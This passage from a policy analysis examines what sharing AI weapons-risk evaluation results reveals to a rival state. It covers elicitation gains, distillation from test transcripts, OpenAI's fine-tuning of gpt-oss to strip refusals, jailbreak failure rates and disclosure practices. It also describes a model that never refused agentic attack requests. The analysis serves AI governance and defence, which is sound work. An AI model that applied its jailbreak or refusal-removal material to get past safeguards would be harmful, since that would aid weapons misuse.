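| State B's best model | 147.6 | 150.0 | 2.4 |
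| State A's lead | 3.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 |

If State B knew only the score of 70, it would see a lead of 8.5 points and might attribute it to a better model. With both scores, it can see that 5.3 of those points seem to come from better elicitation. That part of the lead is worth about four months of progress at the pace assumed earlier, and State B could close it much more cheaply than the rest because it wouldn't have to train a new model. If its testers could match State A's gain, its existing model's score would rise from 50 to about 63.

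State B might fail to do this for two reasons. First, M may respond unusually well to elicitation, perhaps because its developers trained it to use tools and State B's did not. Second, "ordinary prompting" could mean different things in the two countries. If State A first ran M without any tools, much of the 18 points might come from giving it tools. Even so, State B would have a good reason to put more people on elicitation and would know roughly what result to aim for.

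### How large elicitation gains have been

The broadest published estimate comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who reviewed five kinds of technique in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. They expressed each gain as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

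Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain would equal about 11 months of progress in algorithms, and a twentyfold gain about 20 months. These conversions are rough, because the sixfold figure is very uncertain and each technique in the review helped on some tasks and not on others.

Wallace and colleagues found much smaller gains on cyberattack tasks in August 2025. They tried three additions to their main training method: training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, having it propose several next steps and choose the best, and giving it repeated tries at the whole task. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker might manage that many tries against a private copy of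 some software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

The difference probably comes from the models. Much of the 2023 review concerned models with little training in reasoning or tool use, so a simple trick could add a lot. OpenAI had put its 2025 model through extensive reinforcement learning for this kind of work. As developers build elicitation tricks into ordinary training, testers can add less afterwards. A gain of 18 points on a modern model like M would therefore suggest either a weak starting point or a method worth protecting.

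### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own models

Wallace and colleagues pushed their model so hard because OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone could download and train further. Testing the models as released would have missed what a determined attacker could turn them into. The team therefore played the attacker with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

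For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing, improve its web browsing and train it on specialist questions. On one long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

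For cyberattacks, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped, and in 74% of cases the model didn't try it. On the harder practice networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

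On most of the tests, the retrained model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already in use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" danger level in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the study is still a useful example of what a developer was willing to disclose.

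OpenAI published the scores before and after training, comparisons with other companies' models, the general approach, the size of the cyber training set and the methods that failed. It withheld the weights of the retrained models and the details of the training. Wallace and colleagues considered whether the paper might help an attacker and decided that a high-level description was safe enough to publish.

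A rival's developers could still have learned from it that they should start with refusals and browsing when testing a similar model for biology. They could also have learned that having many copies of the model vote on an answer wasted computing time.

State A would reveal more than OpenAI did if it gave the same level of detail about M, because M is its best model and nobody outside has used it. OpenAI was describing a model that it was about to give away and that was weaker than one it already sold, so it had little lead to protect.

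### Whether rivals can safely work together on test methods

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint work on AI safety could help one side more than the other. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compares four areas: ways of verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations, which include weapons-uplift tests. They think verification research and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the last two altogether.

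They don't expect joint work on evaluations to advance the global frontier much, because a test measures a model without improving it. They worry that the work could improve a rival's position relative to the country that shares. Like Guest and Williams, they point to elicitation techniques, which a rival could apply directly to its own models.

Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", the kind of prompt that greatly improved GPT-3's performance. It is valuable in testing, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

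Bucknall and colleagues' second concern is tests with numerical scores. A developer who wants to build a dangerous capability needs to know whether each change to the model has helped, and a good test provides a way to check, even if it comes with no advice on elicitation.

They reply that cooperation need not involve sensitive capabilities. Rivals could work together on making tests more reliable in areas such as false or biased content, where there is little to steal. They could also share general software for running tests, such as Inspect, which the UK AI Safety Institute developed. Using the same software would help each country interpret the other's results.

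This reply is only partly convincing, because choosing a safe subject protects the questions and answers but not a general technique. "Think step by step" spread because it worked on so many kinds of task. If State A taught State B an elicitation technique using harmless chemistry questions, State B could then use it on dangerous ones. The reply is more convincing for topics that don't involve elicitation, such as how to detect that a model has seen the test questions during training.

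It also can't cover everything State A and State B need, because their agreement is about weapons. State B will want to know something about the method to judge whether 70 reflects an honest effort. The two states could agree on the test software, the number of attempts and the computing budget without giving away much, and treat the scaffold and training data separately.

#### The case for sharing more

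Some AI safety researchers think secrecy about capabilities does more harm than good, because developers and governments are more likely to take too few precautions when they underestimate what models can do. These researchers would share test tasks, results and some details of how testers built their agents, since the results are hard to interpret without those details.

They accept that this would speed up AI development somewhat, but expect the effect to be small. The people building frontier models already have a good sense of what those models can do, so published results mainly inform everyone else. Good ideas also tend to occur to several people at about the same time. Step-by-step reasoning was discovered independently by different people within about two months of GPT-3's release, so keeping it secret might not have delayed it for long.

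Another argument for finding and sharing elicitation improvements early is that it would make progress more gradual. If people neglect elicitation now, easy improvements will pile up, and someone may later apply them all at once. What existing models can do would then jump suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

These arguments are about whether disclosure makes the world as a whole safer. State A also cares about its position relative to State B, which a disclosure could weaken even if it made the world safer on balance. The point about independent discovery still applies, because if State B's developers are likely to find a technique within a few months anyway, State A gives up only a few months' lead by sharing it. The point is weaker for a large set of expert-written training data, which nobody is likely to reproduce by chance.

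### What developers can learn from transcripts

State B's developers could use M's transcripts in two ways. Their engineers could read them, or they could train a model on them.

A rival's developers would need to read very few transcripts to learn much about the scaffold. A complete record of M working on one long task includes the opening prompt, the available tools, the commands M gave and what the scaffold did when something went wrong. A good engineer could reconstruct much of the scaffold from that. For this purpose, 5 transcripts out of 1,000 could be nearly as useful as the full set, even if State A thought it was being careful by sharing so few.

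Training on the transcripts would be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers collect the stronger model's answers, discard the bad ones, and train the weaker model to produce similar answers to the same questions. Transcripts that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. AI companies often hide part of this reasoning from ordinary users, but a full transcript from State A would presumably include it.

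Distillation can work with a modest amount of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

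Distillation doesn't always work, however. Wallace and colleagues tried training gpt-oss on records of a stronger model's successes, and this failed even when they had gpt-oss reword the records in its own style first. They attribute most of gpt-oss's failures on these tasks to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. A small set of good examples evidently didn't fix those weaknesses.

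### The 2026 dispute over distillation

How much a rival gains from distillation became a diplomatic question in 2026. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation. By April, the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Later that month, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

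The most detailed accusation came on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from American models over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around restrictions on access from China and found ways to extract the models' reasoning. The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique in general, but said it was the core of these companies' strategy. They also thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

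China rejected the charges. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied similar charges in the spring and said Beijing valued intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China "hit back" again the day after the September advisory.

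The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published evidence doesn't settle this. The advisory says how much text the companies collected, but not how much it improved their models. At least one of its claims also needs explaining, because it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out early that year, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original version, though it might have contributed to later ones. Most of the people making these claims also have an interest in the answer, since American companies want tighter export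 controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

State A would be wise to plan for the possibility that the American view is right. M's transcripts are among the most valuable things in the package if distillation explains most of the catching up, and they still have some value if it is one factor among several, particularly because State B has no other way to get outputs from M.

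### Comparing test transcripts with what distillation needs

Suppose State A's testers let M try each of the 100 tasks ten times, which gives 1,000 transcripts. Agents write a lot as they work, so assume each transcript has 100,000 tokens, for a total of 100 million. The other figures in the table are real. Lawfare reports the figures for Gemini and Claude, which come from Google and Anthropic.

| Collection | Size |
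|---|---|
| All of M's test transcripts (invented) | 1,000 transcripts |
| Answers from o1 in the Shanghai Jiao Tong project | About 5,000 |
| Queries in one attack on Google's Gemini | 100,000 |
| Exchanges between Chinese labs and Anthropic's Claude | 16 million, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts |

There is only one M transcript for every 16,000 exchanges with Claude, but the transcripts are much longer. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, so each of M's transcripts would contain as much text as about a hundred ordinary exchanges. By amount of text, M's full set is about as large as the attack on Gemini, and the Claude campaign is about 160 times larger.

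The transcripts are also less varied than their length suggests. They cover only 100 tasks, and the ten attempts at each task overlap a lot. M also failed 30 of the tasks even at its best, and developers usually train on successes. State B couldn't reproduce M's general ability from so little data. To gain general ability, it would do better to collect millions of answers from models that State A's companies have already released.

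A model needs less data to learn a narrow skill, and M's transcripts are all about weapons and cyberattacks. State B would struggle to collect such answers from released models, because their safeguards would block many of the requests. A few hundred successful transcripts might therefore be more useful to a weapons programme than far more ordinary conversations. The failed experiment with gpt-oss is somewhat reassuring, but it covered only hacking challenges and a model that already had extensive training as an agent, and a less developed model might gain more.

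Training on the transcripts would also ruin the test, since the later scores of State B's models would mean nothing.

The US agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly to make the copied data less useful. State A couldn't do this with M's transcripts, because State B would have no reason to accept altered records as evidence.

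## Checking whether results reveal ways around safeguards

The transcripts discussed so far came from tests of M without its safeguards, so State B couldn't use them to learn how to get past those safeguards. It could learn that from tests with the safeguards on. Suppose State A now plans to release M and wants to know how often a user could get dangerous help from the public version.

### Two tests of one model

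M's score of 70 came from a capability test, which was run with the safeguards removed. A safeguard test measures how often someone can get dangerous help from the model as released. Experts try to get around the safeguards, and each success is a jailbreak. Only the safeguard test needs to produce jailbreaks, because the capability test has no safeguards to get around.

Outside testers who have only the public version of a model may have to jailbreak it to find out what it can do, and their capability transcripts will then contain jailbreaks too. State A can prevent this by giving them the version without safeguards.

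Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separates results about the model's abilities from results about its safeguards. Both names refer to the same trained model, but Fable is the public version and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable. A reader who saw only one of these findings could badly misjudge the danger to the public.

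Suppose State A's red team tries the same 100 tasks on the public version of M and gets it to complete 14. Without safeguards, M completed 70. Anyone who has both scores can work out that about 20% (14/70) of the dangerous help M could give gets past the safeguards, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 29%. If the red team had less time per task than the testers who got the score of 70, the true share is probably higher.

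A breakdown by field would reveal more.

| Field | Tasks completed without safeguards | Tasks completed with safeguards | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Chemical | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Cyberattack | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| All | 70 | 14 | 20% |

The safeguards fail to block nearly half of M's help with cyberattacks, which the overall figure doesn't show. An attacker who saw the table would know to ask for that kind of help first.

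State B could also work backwards from the published score. If State A published only the 14, and State B guessed from State A's earlier models that about 20% gets through, it would estimate M's underlying score at 14 / 0.20, or 70. The guess would be rough because safeguards can change quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

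Davies also found that a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). State B therefore learns little about M's safeguards from the score of 70, and almost everything in a safeguard result would be new to it.

### What can leak, and who could use it

Failure rates by type of attack would show an attacker which approach to try first. Refusal patterns (which requests M refuses and which similar ones it answers) show roughly where the filters' cutoff is. Transcripts of successful attempts are the most dangerous, since a reader may only have to repeat them.

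A series of reports can also reveal weaknesses in older versions of a model. If the cyberattack figure fell from 48% to 5% between two reports, State B would know that the older version had a weakness there, and some customers might still be using that version.

State B could use a jailbreak to collect answers about weapons for distillation, but its specialists could probably find some jailbreaks themselves once M was public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosure most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Many criminals and terrorist groups probably fit that description better than a rival's intelligence service does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training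 its members to jailbreak models.

So State A has to consider what happens if State B loses control of the document. Even a government that wants to keep jailbreaks from terrorists may share the document with several agencies and contractors, any of which could leak it.

### When hiding a weakness helps

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees the cover collapse can avoid it next time and warn others. Hiding a defence, or a weakness in one, works best when attackers are trying for the first time, learn little from each attempt, and can't share what they learn. Secrecy also makes sense when the defender has no fix, because openness would help attackers without improving the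 defence.

Openness does better when attacks are frequent and cheap, attackers share their findings, and outsiders can help find and repair flaws.

Hiding M's weaknesses is useful to State A under these tests before release, when outsiders cannot probe the model. After release, users anywhere can easily probe M and share what they find, so keeping a particular flaw secret mostly allows time to fix it.

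Swire treats surveillance differently. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning it is there, so the camera keeps working through repeated attacks. M's equivalent is monitoring for misuse after the fact. State A should keep the details of this monitoring secret while it uses them, but it can admit that the monitoring exists. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks.

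Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script and were stuck if one step failed. Defenders could therefore often wait until a flaw was fixed before announcing it, and describe it in terms that professionals understood but novices couldn't use. Describing flaws this way probably protects less now, because a novice can ask an AI model to fill in the missing step.

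He also warns that government agencies have strong incentives to hide more about computer security than is good for society. An official who wants to classify every safeguard result should at least be able to say which attacker this would hinder.

### Flaws that developers can repair and flaws that many models share

Shevlane and Dafoe caution against applying the lessons of software directly to AI. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners could fully remove that weakness only by replacing the whole system.

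A model that runs on its developer's servers falls in between. The developer can add a filter for all users at once, but the filter may not stop every attempt. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, an attack that still works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

By the same formula, if State A's testers repeat an attack 300 times after the repair and never succeed, they can rule out a success rate much above 1%, but not a lower one. In practice, monitoring might catch an attacker long before the 300th try.

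Open-weight models are closer to the master-key system, because a developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a flaw in such a model helps attackers for as long as the model is in use.

A flaw may also affect models from several developers. If one developer repairs its model and then publishes the details, it exposes the others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would send each report to everyone affected. Developers and agencies would subscribe to the models or kinds of harm that concern them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients don't pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a shared flaw has to contact each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one standard report to several developers,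 coordinators and incident registries.

### Telling the developer first

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, the developer repairs it, and others learn about it afterwards. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has run this process for software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each one, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix it. It would then publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

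*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending coordinated disclosure from flaws to capabilities. Developers and researchers would report signs of a dangerous new capability to a coordinator inside the US government, which would alert "defenders", such as agencies and companies able to respond, before the public heard about it. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with developers to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

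A capability is harder to deal with than a jailbreak because the developer can't simply patch it. Defending against it may require new software for hospitals or a new vaccine, which could take years, so early warning is valuable.

Both proposals assume that whoever receives the warning is a defender. State B is a defender against terrorists who might misuse M, but also a possible attacker of State A. If the warning is about a jailbreak, State A can reduce the conflict between these roles by fixing its own models before it warns State B's developers. It has no equivalent first step when the warning is about a capability, and State B would learn something from the warning about how good M is.

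### What developers and governments disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 shows what a developer was willing to publish about a jailbreak. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) 18 days later, when the government lifted the controls. The company outlined the jailbreak, reported that a new filter blocked it in over 99% of cases, and conceded that the filter would also block harmless requests more often. It said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards.

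Anthropic also found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the jailbreak had not provided any unusual capability. When the news reached the government, there was no agreed way to express how little the jailbreak had added. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It adds up four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

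On the last measure, a technique scores zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating even though the model hasn't changed. Assessors can also raise the rating if a fix is unlikely soon. Both rules are consistent with Swire's account.

AISI has published figures on how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. Computer Weekly reported AISI's finding that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Davies gave averages of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Figures like these let readers compare protections without learning how to defeat them.

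Developers reveal much less about individual jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require confidentiality. Anthropic requires it even for jailbreaks it has already fixed. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic lets researchers warn other developers, and publish once they have agreed on timing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks himself, sent SpaceXAI a serious one in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

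Governments have also been selective about what they release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (August 2026) noted in *AISN #79* that the White House was not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (September 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. If a close ally with years of experience testing safeguards can lose access to a model, a rival should not expect to see the jailbreaks that testers find.

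### Which safeguard results State A can report

State A can share how strong M's safeguards are fairly freely if it leaves out how to get past them. The 90-day delay below is a judgement. It is far longer than the 18 days in the Fable case, and in line with the few months that software researchers traditionally gave companies to make repairs.

| Safeguard result | Detail for State B | Timing |
|---|---|---|
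| Overall strength | A broad band of expert effort, such as "more than five hours to break" | Fixed dates, describing the safeguards as they were 90 days earlier |
| Failure rates by field | Broad bands, with small groups of tasks merged | After repair and a successful retest, once the older version is out of use |
| Failure rates by type of attack, and refusal patterns | A general description of what State A improved | After the same steps |
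| Prompts and transcripts from successful attempts | None | Never |
| A flaw that State B's models may share | A private warning to the affected developers, with advice on repair | Once State A has repaired its own models |
| A flaw with no known repair | Its effect on the overall band, but no description | In the next regular report after 90 days |

The fixed dates matter because State A would otherwise be tempted to delay its report whenever it had an open flaw, and State B would soon learn that a late report meant an open flaw. If a flaw is still open after 90 days, State A should lower the band. State B would then know that M had become easier to break, but not how. If State A left the band unchanged and State B later found the flaw itself, the false band could destroy trust in the whole agreement.

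The warning about shared flaws is the hardest to get right. State B's developers can repair models on their own servers, but if they have released an open-weight model with the same flaw, they can't repair the copies that other people hold. In that case, State A should limit the warning to what those developers need to protect their hosted models, and neither government should publish the details when the 90 days end.

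## Subtracting what the rival already knows

A result has intelligence value only if it changes what State B believes. When State B estimated M's capability from the score of 70, it had almost no other information. It started by guessing that M was about as good as its own best model, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A better-informed rival would have learned less from the same score.

If State B had already narrowed its standard deviation to 5, the score would have cut it to 3.7, a gain of about 0.4 bits, compared with 1.1 in the original example. Starting from 3, State B would have gained only 0.2 bits.

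But background knowledge can also make a score more informative. Most of the error in State B's estimate comes from not knowing whether M is unusually good or bad at weapons questions. If State B has studied M's predecessors closely enough to cut that error from 5 points to 3, the score reduces the standard deviation of State B's estimate from 5 to 3.0, and the information gain rises from 0.4 bits to about 0.7.

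### What State B can find out without State A's help

State B can use any model that State A's companies have released, through resellers if necessary. The safeguards will hide some of the model's weapons knowledge, but State B can still measure its general ability. State B can learn even more from an open-weight model, because it can download the model, train it to stop refusing and run the agreed test itself.

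Published documents reveal some of what the safeguards hide. Developers' system cards describe dangerous abilities in words, and government institutes often add figures. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured pass rates on expert-level cyber tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute has also reported that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

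Safety frameworks, which California requires large developers to publish, are less useful to a rival. They set out which risks a company tracks and how it plans to respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, in which the company says it will assess how much of its code its own models write. A rival learns what xAI plans to measure, but not the result. Company leaders sometimes reveal more in passing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

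Espionage could produce anything from a rumour about M to a copy of its weights. If State B had the weights, it could run the test itself. It would then learn nothing new about M from State A's report, but it could check whether State A was telling the truth.

State A usually won't know what State B's spies have found. It should therefore estimate the harm from a disclosure twice, assuming first that State B is well informed and then that it is poorly informed, and disclose only if it can accept the higher estimate. The claim that State B already knows a result is convenient for anyone who wants to share it, so an official who makes that claim should be able to name the source State B would have used.

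### Official tests of foreign models

Governments also test each other's models without permission. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, its parent agency. As of August 2026, CAISI had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models, by Just Security's count.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results by fitting a simpler version of the curve State B used for M, with the same slope for every task. DeepSeek's own figures suggested the model was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months.

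The disagreement came largely from the choice of tests. On a public software benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when the testers had it build attacks step by step as an agent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models.

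CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, so Z.ai couldn't record the test questions. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so a reader can't tell from it how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

Evaluators can also work quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark.

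#### What the tester gives away

These reports also contain figures that a Chinese analyst could not easily have obtained. For comparison, CAISI published scores for versions of American models that the public can't use, with their filters switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

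Six days after CAISI released those scores, the joint report gave an average for the leading American models without naming them. The average was 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), and 19 points above Mythos Preview's score. A change in the test setup could explain part of that 19-point difference, since GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, according to The Decoder, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The analyst could therefore conclude that the best American models had moved well beyond Mythos Preview, and estimate roughly how far.

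#### Results from a Chinese institute

Chinese institutes publish weapons-risk results too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into zones separated by early-warning "yellow lines" and more serious "red lines". In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab found that no model it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

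Reporting a model's zone is much like reporting where it falls relative to two thresholds, and the laboratory published zones for several fields at once. The cyber finding is now old. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 harder scenarios to the laboratory's cyberattack test, which suggests that the original ones had become too easy.

### Released, unreleased and government-only models

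Foreign evaluators can test only the models available to them, so State B's uncertainty depends mostly on who has access to M. Every case in the table uses a score of 70. The starting uncertainties are invented, but the first is close to the margin of error that Epoch AI gives for a widely tested public model.

| Type of model | State B's standard deviation before the report | After the report | Information gained |
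|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 bits |
| Unreleased, like M | 10 | 4.8 | 1.1 bits |
| Government-only | 15 | 5.2 | 1.5 bits |

If the model has been released, State B learns almost nothing new about its general capability from the score. State B may still learn something about the model's ability to help with weapons, because it could only test the version with safeguards.

State B may not know that a government-only model exists, in which case learning that there is a report on it could be more useful to State B than the score. If an agency has trained the model specially for cyber operations, a high score on those tasks strongly indicates what the agency wanted the model for but reveals little about its general capability.

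The unreleased case matters more as developers hold models back for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to build AI safely, and describes steps his company, Anthropic, has already taken. According to a passage quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters. It also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

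A pause like this widens the gap between the models outsiders can test and the best model the company has. Suppose State A's companies normally release a model two months after finishing it, and their models improve by 1.3 points a month. The best private model is then about 2.6 points ahead of the best public one. If the companies wait eight months instead and keep training new models meanwhile, the gap grows to 10.4 points. State B would underestimate State A by that much if it looked only at released models, and a report on the best private model would correct most of the error.

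A delay in training has the opposite effect, because the next model doesn't exist yet, but it is easy to confuse with a delay in release. Johnson describes Anthropic's six-week delay as a delay to the release of its latest model, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company delayed pretraining. A foreign analyst who relied on the news article might credit Anthropic with a finished model that it had not begun to train. One reader of the post also wondered whether Anthropic had just completed a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A report on unreleased models would settle questions that public announcements leave open, so it is more useful to a rival when developers are holding models back.

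Withholding a model from release doesn't keep it entirely secret. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to evaluate its models. This helps oversight, but it also means more people outside the company know what its unreleased models can do.

### How quickly a result loses its value

State B estimated M at 156.5, which is 6.5 points ahead of its own best model, or about five months of progress at the assumed pace. If State A reports the score six months late, State B's best model will have improved from 150 to 157.8, so by its own estimate State B would be reading about a level it had already passed.

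The estimate of M has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so there is only about a 60% chance that State B has caught up with M.

State B also still learns a good deal about State A's current models. State A has presumably kept working, and State B can project the old figure forward:

156.5 + 6 × 1.3 = 164.3

If the monthly pace has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, projecting six months ahead adds an error of 3.6, and the total becomes √(4.8² + 3.6²), or 6.0. Without the report, State B's uncertainty about State A's current best model would have been about 10.6. The late score therefore provides about 0.8 bits, roughly three-quarters of what an on-time score would have provided. Delay protects State A's lead less than it seems to, because a rival that knows where State A stood six months ago can roughly estimate where it stands now.

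The projection would be wrong if State A had made a sudden leap or run into trouble since the test. Delay is most useful for hiding such changes.

#### How long a real lead lasts

Official comparisons of American and Chinese models give some idea of how long a rival takes to reach a disclosed level. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. The table shows its findings alongside CAISI's.

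| Chinese model | Evaluator | What it tested | Approximate lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
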